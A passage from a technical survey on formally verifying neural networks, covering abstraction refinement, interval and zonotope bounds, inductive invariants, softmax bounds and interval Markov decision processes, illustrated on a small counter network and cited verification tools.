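The counterexample breaks in M because the path can reach state 1, which has no step into U, but cannot yet reach state 2, which has one. After M is split into {1} and {2}, the checker finds no path to U within two steps, and the loop ends with a proof. If the property is instead "no failure within three tokens", the checker returns the path Z, {1}, {2}, U. The sets of states reached along this path are {0}, {1}, {2} and {3}, so the counterexample is real, and the string aaa produces it.

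Some counterexamples are infinite. "Every run that enters M eventually leaves it" is true of the network, but the coarse abstraction has a path that stays in M forever. Clarke and colleagues check such a loop by unrolling it into a finite path, whose necessary length depends on the size of the smallest cluster in the loop. M has two concrete states, so a run with three consecutive steps in M would have to repeat one. No such run exists, because the network goes from 1 to 2 and then leaves M, so the algorithm again splits M.

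Many clusters also contain states that are neither reachable along the path nor able to take the next step. The algorithm can put these on either side of the split, and Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split with the fewest new clusters is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in all cases. Their heuristic always removes the counterexample but may create more clusters than necessary. They tested the method on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements). Two other model checkers could not verify the design, but their method took three refinement steps and found a previously unknown bug.

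They prove that the loop always terminates, because a finite system has finitely many concrete states and every cluster must keep at least one. This argument does not apply to a network with real-valued hidden vectors, because its clusters can be split forever. In Kolen's doubling system, for instance, any two nearby points eventually separate, so new spurious paths can keep appearing however fine the partition is. Following a path is also harder, because it requires computing the image of a whole set of hidden vectors rather than of a short list like {1}.

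### The number of cells

Grids are the simplest way to divide a hidden space. With m intervals on each of k axes, a grid has m^k cells:

| Axes | Intervals per axis | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 6 | 40 | 4.1 billion |
| 50 | 2 | 1.1 × 10^15 |

The third row is DeepStellar's finest grid. On its training audio, the speech recogniser entered 15.8 million cells, only about 0.4% of the grid. An analyst who wants sound edges cannot assume that the network never enters the other cells. If enclosing the image of one cell under one input took a millisecond, covering the whole grid would take 47 days for each possible input.

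Finer grids do not necessarily have fewer edges per cell, because the image of a cell rarely lines up with the grid. Even an image no wider than a cell can overlap two intervals on every axis, so with six axes it can touch 2^6 = 64 cells. This is true at any resolution, although the cells it touches are closer together on a finer grid.

The fourth row uses a network with 50 hidden units and only two intervals per unit. This scheme maps the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) to (1, 0, 0), for example. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the number of clusters grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. Marzouk adds that there is no known method for choosing the resolution in advance. A grid that is too coarse merges strings that are not Nerode equivalent, and one that is too fine makes the automaton unmanageable.

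Grids divide the space by position, but the most efficient clusters may be unrelated to position. To check a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, Clarke, Grumberg and Long grouped numbers by their remainder after division by 5, then repeated the check for 7, 9, 11 and 32. The five remainders uniquely identify any number below 110,880, which covers all 65,536 possible 16-bit results. This works because the remainder of a sum or product depends only on the remainders of the numbers being added or multiplied. Trained networks don't come with a comparable rule for grouping hidden vectors.

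### Directions that the grid leaves free

Keeping only a few principal components makes the grid smaller but each cell much larger. A cell on three principal components restricts a hidden vector's position along three directions and leaves all others free. In DeepSpeech's 4,096-dimensional state space, each cell therefore extends without limit, or up to the bounds of the units, in 4,093 directions. The recorded vectors vary little in those directions and occupy only a thin layer of each cell, but a sound edge set has to account for the whole cell.

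Small variation in the data does not mean that a direction has little effect on the network. Add a second hidden unit g to the counter network:

h' = ReLU(h + g + 1 − 3b), g' = ReLU(g − 1), starting from h = g = 0.

On every real run g stays at 0, and the network behaves as before. The first principal component of any data is therefore h, and keeping only that direction gives the clusters h < 1, 1 ≤ h < 3 and h ≥ 3. These contain the same reachable states as Z, M and U, but they also contain vectors with any non-negative g. With h = 0 and g = 2, token a leads to h' = 3, so Z now has an edge to U. Both Z and M have edges to all three clusters, so the abstraction cannot rule out failure on the first token.

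Splitting the cells at g = 1 ensures that, in the region where g ≤ 1, Z again leads only to Z and M. The next value of g there is ReLU(g − 1) = 0, so a run that starts in the region stays in it. Dividing h more finely doesn't help, because from h = 0 a large enough g can still produce any larger value of h. In a network with thousands of discarded directions, the analyst must either find the cuts that matter or compute a region that is certain to contain every reachable vector and restrict each cell to it.

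### Edges drawn from observed transitions

In DeepStellar, Du and colleagues draw edges only from recorded runs. The induction then fails when the network first takes an unrecorded step, because the model has no edge for that step.

An even sparser version takes the edges of each cluster from a single hidden vector. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) attribute this method to Omlin and Giles (1996). The search starts from the initial vector, follows every token, and explores each new cluster only from the first vector to reach it. With the clusters Z, M and U, it enters M at h = 1. From there, token a leads to h = 2, which is in M, and token b leads to Z. The search has already reached both clusters, so it stops. The resulting automaton has no cluster U, so a model checker would certify that the network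 never fails.

Exploration from concrete vectors is sound if it continues until no new vector appears. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes this for recurrent networks. Each input string produces a hidden vector, and strings with the same vector share an automaton state because any later input affects them identically. If exploration finishes, the automaton represents every possible internal state. Exploration of the counter network finishes after finding 0, 1, 2 and 3, but exploration of the contracting network never finishes because every additional token can produce new values of h.

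Abstractions used for explanation and debugging don't need to be sound. A missing transition makes them less complete, but no guarantee depends on it. *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) groups similar hidden states into a finite state machine that developers can inspect. In a study with 28 programmers, those who used it identified the causes of misclassifications more accurately than those who used LIME, a popular explanation technique.

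### Finite models published for recurrent networks

Weiss and colleagues extract automata by refining a partition in response to counterexamples, much as Clarke and colleagues do. The learning algorithm L* queries the network on particular strings and proposes a small automaton, which Weiss and colleagues compare with a clustered model built from one vector per cluster. Where the two disagree on a string, they run the network on it to see which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, they return the string to L*, and if the clustered model is wrong, they add one cluster to it.

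Suppose the proposal for the counter network is the correct four-state automaton and the clustered model uses Z, M and U. The strings a and aa both lead to M in the clustered model, but to different states in the proposal. Those states differ on the continuation a, so the procedure runs the network on aa and aaa. The network fails only on aaa, which agrees with the proposal, so the procedure separates h = 2 from h = 1.

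This kept the automata small. On languages from random ten-state automata, most extracted automata had 10 or 11 states and agreed with their networks on over 99% of test strings, even at length 1,000. For comparison, Weiss and colleagues applied a grid with two intervals per hidden unit to the same networks. After 1,000 seconds, the grid automata were incomplete, often had over 60,000 states, and covered almost none of the strings of length 1,000.

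Every counterexample the procedure returns is a string that the network and the proposed automaton classify differently, so the method is good at exposing errors. For example, one network classified all of its 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly but accepted "25.net" as an email address. The method cannot prove that errors are absent, and Weiss and colleagues state that agreement between the two finite models does not guarantee agreement with the network. In one experiment, the method returned a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

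Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, come closer to a sound construction. They trained networks with 20 ReLU units to reproduce handwritten shapes. The networks compute a system's next state from its current one, so they fit the recurrent pattern. Starting from the range of the sample data, the researchers repeatedly cut cells in half wherever the cut separated enough of the sampled points, and obtained 28 cells for one shape and 27 for another. Verification software then computed an enclosure of each cell's image under the network, and every cell that this enclosure touched became a successor. Up to this point, the edges cover all vectors in a cell, not just sampled ones.

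Their next step weakens the guarantee. A cell often has an edge to itself only because the system needs several steps to cross the cell, and such loops cause false alarms. They therefore removed a loop if no sampled run stayed in the cell for more than 100 steps. But the network can still stay in the cell for a step. Removing the edge from M to M in the counter network, for example, would lead to the false conclusion that every visit to M lasts one token; the string aa is a counterexample. They also partitioned only the range of the sample data, assuming that the network does not leave it.

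Yang and colleagues then checked three formulas, all true of the finite models. Two of them state that some run reaches a particular cell or moves between two cells. An abstraction with extra edges does not preserve such properties, so the network itself may have no such run. The third states that in every run from a certain cell, the next cell is another particular cell. This kind of property can carry over to the network, but only if they removed no loop from the starting cell, or if "next" means the next different cell.

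The computation needed to enclose images limits the size of such models. *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems* (2024) reports that this computational burden depends heavily on the network's structure and is easier to handle for networks with fewer layers and neurons. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, refine the enclosures instead of the clusters. They split the range of a unit's input so that the enclosure of ReLU is exact on each part, and do this only at the time steps that contribute most to the property.

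An analyst can also avoid the question of soundness by using the finite model in place of the network. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, extract a finite-state controller from a recurrent network that chooses actions in a system it can observe only partly. They combine the controller with a finite model of the system and pass both to a verification tool. If the specification fails, they use the tool's diagnostic information in the next iteration of the method. The guarantee holds if the extracted controller runs the system, however poorly it imitates the network. In their experiments, the method came within 2% of the best known benchmark values. It works for controllers with a modest number of actions, but not when people want to use the network itself, as with a speech recogniser.

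## Bounding hidden states by abstract interpretation

To draw sound edges between clusters, a verifier must account for every hidden vector the network can produce from any vector in a cell. With hundreds of hidden units, the exact set of these vectors is usually too complicated to compute, so verifiers compute a simpler set that is certain to contain it. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced this technique, called abstract interpretation, in 1977 for analysing computer programs without running them.

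### Shapes that never lose a reachable point

The analyst first chooses a family of shapes that a computer can store in a few numbers, such as boxes. Each operation F in the network then needs a rule F# that turns a shape S containing the possible inputs into a shape containing the possible outputs:

F(h) is in F#(S) for every h in S.

The rule may add points that the layer cannot produce, but it must keep every point that the layer can. Rules with this property can be applied in sequence through any number of layers, and the final shape then contains every output the network can produce from inputs in the first shape. If the final shape contains only safe states, the network is safe for all those inputs. If it contains any unsafe states, either the network can fail or the shape is too large, and the analysis cannot determine which.

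The simplest shape is a box, which stores one interval per hidden unit. Subtracting [c, d] from [a, b] gives [a − d, b − c], the worst case at each end. ReLU turns [a, b] into [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)].

### Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

Boxes forget how units depend on each other. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input u between 0 and 1, so that h1 = u and h2 = u, and the network computes y = h1 − h2. The result is always 0, but three common shapes give different answers:

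- **Intervals** give [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], because nothing records that both units hold the same number.
- **Zonotopes** write every unit as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each between −1 and 1. Here u = 0.5 + 0.5e, so h1 and h2 are both 0.5 + 0.5e, and subtraction gives exactly 0.
- **Linear (polyhedral) bounds** store a lower and an upper linear function of earlier units for each unit. To bound y, the verifier substitutes these functions backwards until only inputs remain, which gives u − u = 0 on both sides.

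Zonotopes and linear bounds are exact as long as the network only adds and multiplies by constants. Both must approximate ReLU. Let x lie between −1 and 1 and let r = ReLU(x). The tightest linear upper bound is r ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. The lower bounds r ≥ 0, r ≥ x and r ≥ 0.5x are all valid. The usual zonotope rule bounds r between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5.

| Quantity | True range | Intervals | Zonotope | Linear, using r ≥ 0 | Linear, using r ≥ 0.5x |
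|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1] |
| r − 0.5x | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1.5] | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |

The best lower bound for r therefore depends on how the network later uses r, so verifiers can adjust the bounds to suit the property being proved.

In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured how much it matters to track the relations between units. Their verifier, PROVER, checks speech classifiers, which square the signal and take logarithms before the recurrent network reads it. With linear bounds for these two operations, a basic version of PROVER certified 86% of the test recordings at the smaller of two noise levels and 70% at the larger. Replacing only these bounds with intervals lowered the rates to 61% and 20%.

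### Intervals on the counter network

The counter network updates its state by h' = ReLU(h + 1 − 3b), where b is 0 for token a and 1 for token b. To allow any token, let b range over [0, 1]. The largest result comes from b = 0 and the smallest from b = 1, so [0, 1] becomes [0, 2], and an upper end of k always becomes k + 1. Starting from h = 0, the intervals after one, two and three tokens are

[0, 1], [0, 2], [0, 3].

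The first two intervals lie below 3, so no string of two tokens makes the network fail, whatever the token distribution. The four-state abstraction proved the same result, but it needed a partition. The third interval contains 3, so it cannot rule out failure on three tokens, and the network does fail on aaa. The intervals also contain values the network never takes, such as 1.5, but these don't loosen the bounds here because the network reaches both ends of each interval.

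Restricting the inputs can make a proof possible for strings of any length. Suppose every third token is b. After two free tokens, h is in [0, 2], and token b sends that interval to 0. The intervals therefore repeat every three tokens and never reach 3.

If the source's only restriction is that it never sends three a's in a row, the intervals still grow to [0, 3] and give the same false alarm as the nondeterministic abstraction.

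### Unrolling the network

The calculation for three tokens used three copies of the network, each passing its state to the next. This unrolling turns a recurrent network into a feed-forward one, in which signals run in only one direction, so existing verifiers can handle it.

Unrolling loses no precision by itself. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) encodes the unrolled ReLU network as an optimisation problem with linear constraints and integer variables. However, with n memory units and t tokens, unrolling adds (t − 1) · n units, and the worst-case time for exact verification grows exponentially with the number of units. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), Jacoby, Barrett and Katz ran the tool of Akintunde and colleagues on a small network for 180 steps and stopped it after 24 hours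 without an answer.

Pushing shapes through the copies is much faster, but each step starts from the previous step's excess. Consider a network with two units and no inputs:

x' = 0.7x − 0.7y, y' = 0.7x + 0.7y.

Suppose each step of a recurrent network rotates a two-unit hidden state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by about 1%. An upright box around a rotated square is larger than the square, so the interval for each unit grows by a factor of 1.4 per step. After eight steps, the true set of states is back in its original orientation and about 8% smaller, but the box is almost 15 times as wide as at the start. Zonotopes avoid this growth because they are exact for linear steps. In a real network, each ReLU or other nonlinear function adds some overestimation.

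*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu et al., 2019) gave the first guaranteed robustness bounds for gated recurrent networks. For a correctly classified input, it searches for a large certified radius ε, meaning that changing every input number by up to ε cannot change the label. For each trial ε, it bounds all outputs with linear functions, checks whether the bounds guarantee that the correct label still scores highest, and adjusts ε by binary search.

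They cut images of handwritten digits into 4, 7 or 14 slices and fed the slices one by one to LSTMs with 32 hidden units. They also ran an attack, which gives an upper limit on the true radius:

| Slices | Average certified radius | Average size of successful attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The true radius lies between the two middle columns. As the sequence gets longer, the certified radius halves but the attacks need larger changes, which suggests that much of the decline in the certified radius comes from looser bounds. The table isn't enough to confirm this, because each row is a different trained network.

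Ko et al. and Ryou et al. both obtained smaller radii for early parts of a sequence than for late ones. Ko et al. attribute this to the task, because an early pen stroke affects everything drawn after it. Ryou et al. attribute it to approximation error from the early steps, which passes through all the later ones. Both effects probably contribute.

A certified radius is also a narrower result than a safety proof for the whole network. It covers only sequences within ε of one recorded sequence, so certificates for 100 test images cover only 100 small neighbourhoods.

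### Invariants that cover every length

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains the initial state and that no allowed step can leave. Checking a single step from every state in the set therefore covers strings of every length. For the contracting network h' = 0.5h + 0.5x, with x equal to 0 or 1, the interval [0, 1] is an invariant. It contains the initial state 0, and if h and x are both in [0, 1], so is h'.

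Finding an invariant is harder than checking one. One method is to apply the network step repeatedly and enlarge the interval until it stops growing. On the contracting network this gives [0, 0.5], [0, 0.75], [0, 0.875] and so on, but never reaches [0, 1]. Program analysers often force such a search to stop by widening, which sets a bound to infinity if it keeps growing. The result here is [0, ∞), which is correct but useless. The counter network has no better invariant if the run continues after failure, because further a's increase h without limit.

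Jacoby and colleagues guess an invariant from a template and then check it. Their template bounds each memory unit by a multiple of the number of steps so far. In their example a memory unit v follows v' = ReLU(v + x), with inputs between −3 and 3, and the question is whether v can reach 16 within five steps. The guess is that v is at most 3(t − 1) before step t:

1. Before the first step, v = 0 and 3 · 0 = 0, so the bound holds.
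2. If v is at most 3(t − 1) before step t, it is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t afterwards, which is the bound for the next step.

After five steps v is therefore at most 15. The second check involves only one copy of the network, and a feed-forward verifier can do it. If the verifier finds a counterexample to the check, the multiple is too small and the search raises it. If the invariant holds but doesn't imply the property, the search lowers the multiple. When a layer has several memory units, changing one bound can invalidate another, so an optimisation solver chooses the bounds together.

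On the small network where exact unrolling failed, this took 2.5 seconds for the same 180 steps. Jacoby and colleagues also ran 2,850 queries on six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 units each, with sequences of 2 to 20 steps and changes of up to 0.01 to each input number. They proved 67% of the queries, with a median time of 5.39 seconds and a maximum of 95 minutes, and the other 33% were inconclusive.

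These tests were modest. Each recurrent layer had only 2, 4 or 8 memory units, the inputs were random points held constant over time, and each query compared the winning label only with the runner-up. The method also succeeded less often on longer sequences, because the bounds keep growing with t while the units' values usually level off. An invariant with a growing bound therefore avoids the computation of unrolling but keeps some of the looseness of unrolled bounds.

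### Gates and products

The LSTM and similar networks use gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its current input and hidden state. A gate g multiplies a stored value c, which sets how much of c the network keeps. Gated layers are harder to verify than plain recurrent layers because g and c are both uncertain and their product is not linear.

Suppose g lies in [0, 1] and c in [0, 2], and we want to bound the amount forgotten, c − gc. Its true range is [0, 2]. Interval arithmetic bounds the product gc by [0, 2] and then the difference by [0, 2] − [0, 2] = [−2, 2], which includes impossible negative values. The linear bounds 0 ≤ gc ≤ c recover the exact range. But gc ≤ 2g is also a correct upper bound, and it gives only c − gc ≥ c − 2g ≥ −2, so what one can prove depends on which correct bounds one chooses, as it does for ReLU.

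An LSTM also multiplies the outputs of curved functions, as in σ(x) · tanh(y), where the sigmoid function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The product is a curved surface over x and y, and the verifier needs one plane below it and one above. Ko and colleagues search for each plane by gradient descent, which is slow and not guaranteed to find the best one.

Ryou and colleagues instead sample 100 points and compute the plane that fits most closely under the surface at those points. The plane may still rise above the surface between samples, which would make the bound unsound. They find the largest violation by checking the corners of the box and the points where the slope of the difference between the plane and the surface is zero, then lower the plane by that amount. The resulting bound holds for every x and y in the box, so sampling affects only how tight it is.

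In a small worked example by Ryou and colleagues, a single LSTM cell is robust if the difference between two outputs is positive for every allowed input. Using the tightest plane for each product gives a lower bound of −0.11 on this difference, which is too low to prove robustness. They then compute five valid planes per product and take a weighted average of them, using gradient descent to choose weights that raise the bound. Any weighted average of valid planes is also valid, so the result remains sound. The averaging raises the bound to 0.01, which proves that the cell is robust.

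The next table shows the share of 100 correctly classified digit images that PROVER certified when every input number could change by up to 0.01:

| Slices | Hidden units | LSTM layers | Certified, tightest planes | Certified, mixed planes | Time with mixed planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 s |
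| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 s |

Quadrupling the number of units did not lower the certified rate, but increasing the number of slices from four to seven lowered it by almost a third, so sequence length limits this kind of verifier more than network width does. On a seven-slice network with changes to the first slice only, the simpler version of PROVER took 65 seconds per image and the mixed version took 348, compared with 2,160 for POPQORN. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes Cert-RNN, which passes zonotopes through the network, obtains tighter bounds than POPQORN and runs at least 19 times faster.

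Ryou and colleagues also certified some inputs for a motion-sensor classifier with four LSTM layers of 256 units, the largest network in their study. For speech, they measured noise in decibels relative to the loudest point of the recording. On a classifier of single spoken words with two LSTM layers of 50 units, they certified 75% of recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. Noise at −100 dB is 1/100,000 of the peak. A 16-bit recording stores sound in steps of about 1/33,000 of full scale, so the certified changes are smaller than one step. For a classifier of spoken digits, they certified noise at −80 dB, about three steps for a recording at full volume. The proofs are valid, but they cover only noise too quiet for any listener to notice, not ordinary background sounds.

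### An estimated score and a certified radius

Marble, the counted model that estimates how often a synonym changes a network's output, is much faster than any of these verifiers. Du and colleagues report an average of 0.03 seconds per input, against 52.8 minutes for POPQORN, a ratio of about 100,000. They measured these times on one LSTM that sorts short texts by topic. With a limit of 12 hours, POPQORN finished only 42 of the test sentences, and it did not finish on the larger networks for comments and film reviews. Marble also needs a one-time refinement of its model, which took about 90 seconds on average for this dataset.

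Marble estimates the probability that the label stays the same when words are replaced with random synonyms. POPQORN computes a distance in the space of word vectors within which no change, random or adversarial, can alter the label. Even when Marble's estimate is 0.95, there may be a synonym that always changes the label. The estimate may also be wrong, because Marble averages over all hidden vectors in a cluster.

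Both limitations appear in the earlier example where the counter network outputs "fail" or "safe" and a and b are synonyms, as long as Marble has not yet split M. At h = 1 the output is always "safe", and at h = 2 a random choice between the two tokens gives "safe" half the time. On runs that choose tokens by fair coin flips until failure, Marble therefore reports the probability of "safe" as 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 5/6 in both states, but the true values are 1 at h = 1 and 1/2 at h = 2.

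At h = 1 on token a, the network computes ReLU(2 − 3b), which stays below 3 as long as b is greater than −1/3, so the certified radius is 1/3. The guarantee holds for every real b within that radius. But token b lies at distance 1, outside the radius, so the certificate doesn't show that swapping a for b is harmless, although it is. Words in a language model's vocabulary are also isolated points, and a certified radius around one of them may contain no other word.

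This helps to explain why Marble ranked words better in the attack experiments. Attacks on the words POPQORN rated most robust succeeded in 10% of cases, almost as often as attacks on random words and more than twice as often as attacks on the words Marble rated most robust. The test favoured Marble because the attacks swapped synonyms, the same change Marble samples when it builds its model. A small certified radius can also result from a loose bound rather than a sensitive word. It is reasonable to prefer Marble's score for monitoring a running system, but only the certified radius can support a proof.

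### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent networks with a nearly linear update, which suits methods based on invariants. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) gives a condition under which the width of the hidden-state interval settles for a linear update h' = Ah + input. The condition is that r, the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix A, is below 1. Each step then shrinks the current interval before the new input widens it. If the input adds at most δ on either side, the deviation stays below δ/(1 − r) for sequences of any length. With r = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.1.

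The condition depends on the boxes as well as the network. The turning network above fails it, with r = 1.4, even though its states shrink. The formal result in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection* covers only a toy linear system. The paper also trains a detector of harmful prompts on top of the language model Mamba-130M, but its claims about the detector's performance are empirical, and the detector separated harmful from harmless prompts no better than a simple linear classifier.

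*A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (2026) handles updates whose coefficients depend on the input, as they do in Mamba. It studies a single number h that follows

h' = a · h + (1 − a) · c,

where the input determines both a, which lies between 0 and 1, and the target c. Each step moves h part of the way towards c. If every target lies between −M and M, the interval [−M, M] is therefore an invariant. The paper compares two runs from the same starting point whose targets differ by at most η and whose speeds differ by a factor of at most e^ρ. It bounds the gap between them by

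η + 2M · tanh(ρ/2)

for sequences of any length. If the targets agree and the speeds differ by about 10% (ρ = 0.1), the gap is at most about 0.1M.

This result is length-independent, which unrolling cannot achieve, but its scope is narrow. The proof requires a diagonal matrix and real coefficients, which excludes the complex-valued update of Mamba-3. The certificates also cover one block at a time, assuming a bound on that block's normalised input, so they don't provide a guarantee for a complete language model.

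### Attention and softmax

A transformer reads a whole context without a recurrent state, so its depth does not grow with the number of tokens. The number of quantities to bound still grows, because each position can attend to all earlier ones. An invariant like [0, 1] for the contracting network doesn't apply directly, because the stored state gains new rows with each token.

Transformer attention computes a score for each earlier token as the product of two vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of a value stored for each token. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) lists two matrix multiplications and the softmax as the operations that need approximation, and describes transformer verification as "at a very early stage". The multiplications raise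 the same problem as gates because both factors are uncertain.

Bounding each softmax weight separately also loosens the output bounds, because it ignores the constraint that the weights sum to 1. Suppose two tokens have values 2 and 1, and both scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Each weight can then be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73. Separate bounds on the weights give an output range of 0.81 to 2.19, although a weighted average of 2 and 1 must lie between 1 and 2. The true range is 1.27 to 1.73.

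The exact range is easy to compute. If one score rises while the others stay fixed, the output moves steadily towards that token's value, so its extremes occur when every score is at one end of its interval. The output is largest when tokens with values above some dividing point have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. After sorting the tokens by value, the verifier only has to try each dividing point, which for 1,000 tokens means about 1,000 combinations instead of 2^1000.

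*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) uses exact optimisation over the softmax to tighten linear bounds. Its authors tested the resulting verifier, Vertex-CROWN, on small attention blocks with a softmax over K = 4 or 6 scores and vectors of d = 16 or 32 numbers. The comparison method ABCrown-BaB splits the problem into cases and had 600 seconds for each:

| Block | Size of the changes | Vertex-CROWN | ABCrown-BaB |
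|---|---|---|---|
| K = 4, d = 16 | 0.05 | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| K = 4, d = 32 | 0.03 | 50.0% | 29.2% |

Vertex-CROWN took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial, and ABCrown-BaB took 268 to 395 seconds. Alpha-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds to each problem, did better on a block with a residual connection, which adds the input back to the output. The percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so there were probably few trials. On the larger of these two blocks, the better method still left half the cases unproved, and language models stack dozens of far wider blocks over thousands of tokens.

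*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) cites earlier transformer certifiers by Shi and colleagues, Bonaert and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues, which also prove robustness to small input changes. None of the 2026 results described here certifies a complete language model or shows that one never writes a particular kind of text.

The problem is harder still when a language model writes its own input, because the bounds must cover every token it might choose. The nondeterministic model has to include each token unless the bounds show that its probability is zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so every string is possible, and it is more useful to ask how probable a string is. The same linear bounds can enclose the softmax that produces the next-token probabilities, which gives the lower and upper limits that an interval Markov decision process needs.

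## Interval Markov decision processes

An interval Markov decision process (interval MDP) has a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability instead of a single number. The bounds for a cluster cover every concrete state in it, so they hold for both h = 1 and h = 2 in the counter network, whereas a single probability would fit neither.

### Bounds over a whole cluster

Write p_h(D) for the probability that the network enters cluster D on the next token when its hidden state is h. For two clusters C and D, the bounds are

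lower(C→D) = the smallest p_h(D) over all h in C,

upper(C→D) = the largest p_h(D) over all h in C.

The bounds depend on the input model, because p_h(D) is the total probability of the tokens that lead from h into D. With fair coin tosses, the counter network has these bounds:

| From | to Z | to M | to U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| M | 1/2 | [0, 1/2] | [0, 1/2] |
| U | 0 | 0 | 1 |

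A distribution over the next clusters is allowed if each probability lies within its bounds and the probabilities add up to 1. From M, half the probability always goes to Z, and M and U can share the other half in any proportion. All of that half goes to M from the hidden state h = 1, and to U from h = 2.

With real-valued hidden vectors, the analyst cannot try every h in C, but any number below the true minimum is a valid lower bound, and any number above the true maximum a valid upper bound. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) describes a method for noisy systems that works well for tokens. For each token, the analyst encloses the set of states the network can reach from C. If the enclosure lies entirely inside D, the token's probability counts towards both bounds. If it only partly overlaps D, the probability counts towards the upper bound alone.

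In the contracting network h' = 0.5h + 0.5x with four cells of width 1/4, each cell has one successor per token. The lower and upper bounds on each transition probability are therefore equal, and the four cells form an exact Markov chain. The network is in the top cell exactly when the last two tokens were a's, which has probability 1/4 from the second step on.

Like any Markov decision process, the model can also have actions, but the counter network with random tokens has only one per cluster.

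### Robust value iteration

A model checker computes failure probabilities for an interval MDP backwards from the end of the run. Let V_k(C) be the highest probability of failing within k tokens from cluster C. For k = 0 it is 1 for U and 0 for the other clusters. For one more token,

V_(k+1)(C) = max Σ p(D) · V_k(D), summed over all clusters D,

where the maximum is over all allowed distributions p from C. Using the minimum instead gives the lowest probability of failure. This procedure is called robust value iteration.

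A simple rule finds the distribution with the highest expected value without checking every extreme distribution. A cluster with 21 successors, each with a probability between 1/42 and 3/42, has 3,879,876 extreme distributions. The rule starts every successor at its lower bound, then gives the remaining probability to the successor with the highest value until it reaches its upper bound, then to the next highest, until no probability is left. Suppose three successors have values 0.9, 0.5 and 0 and bounds [0.1, 0.5], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.4]. The lower bounds use up 0.4. Of the remaining 0.6, the first successor takes 0.4 and the second 0.2, so the maximum is 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.65. Filling the successors with the lowest values first gives the minimum, 0.34.

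In the counter network, the maximum always gives M's free half to U. The recursion is therefore

V_(k+1)(Z) = ½ V_k(Z) + ½ V_k(M),

V_(k+1)(M) = ½ V_k(Z) + ½.

| Tokens left | V for Z | V for M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| 10 | 880/1,024 | 935/1,024 |

In the minimum, the free half of the probability always goes to M, so the model never reaches U and the lower bound is 0. The interval for the probability of failure within three tokens is [0, 0.375], and the true value is 0.125. For ten tokens, the interval is [0, 0.859], and the true value is 0.508. The upper bound is the probability that two a's occur in a row, because it is computed as if h were 2 at every visit to M. Of the 1,024 strings of ten tokens, 144 have no two a's in a row, so the upper bound for ten tokens is 880/1,024.

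These intervals are wide, but we can still use them to decide some properties. "Failure within 10 tokens has probability at most 0.9" holds for the network because the upper bound, 0.859, is below 0.9. "At most 0.5" remains undecided because 0.5 lies inside the interval. If we split M into {1} and {2}, every transition probability becomes a single number, and value iteration returns the exact probability, 65/128. This exceeds 0.5, so the second property is false.

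### Why the true probability lies inside the interval

Let P_k(h) be the network's true probability of failing within k tokens from hidden state h. The proof shows by induction on k that P_k(h) ≤ V_k(C) for every h in C.

For k = 0 both sides are 1 in U and 0 elsewhere. Now suppose that the claim holds for k tokens, and take some h in C. The next token moves the network into a state of some cluster D, and from there it fails with probability at most V_k(D). Averaging over the tokens gives

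P_(k+1)(h) ≤ Σ p_h(D) · V_k(D).

The probabilities p_h(D) all lie within the bounds for C, so they form one of the allowed distributions. The maximum over all allowed distributions is at least the sum for this one, so P_(k+1)(h) ≤ V_(k+1)(C). The same argument with the inequalities reversed proves the lower bound.

The proof uses only two conditions. The token probabilities must depend only on the current hidden state, and the true distribution must be among the allowed ones for every h in the cluster. The proof does not use lumpability. Gracia and Lahijanian define a sound abstraction by the second condition.

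### Probabilities that change at every step

For the counter network, the intervals do not describe a single Markov chain in which each transition has a fixed but unknown probability within its interval.

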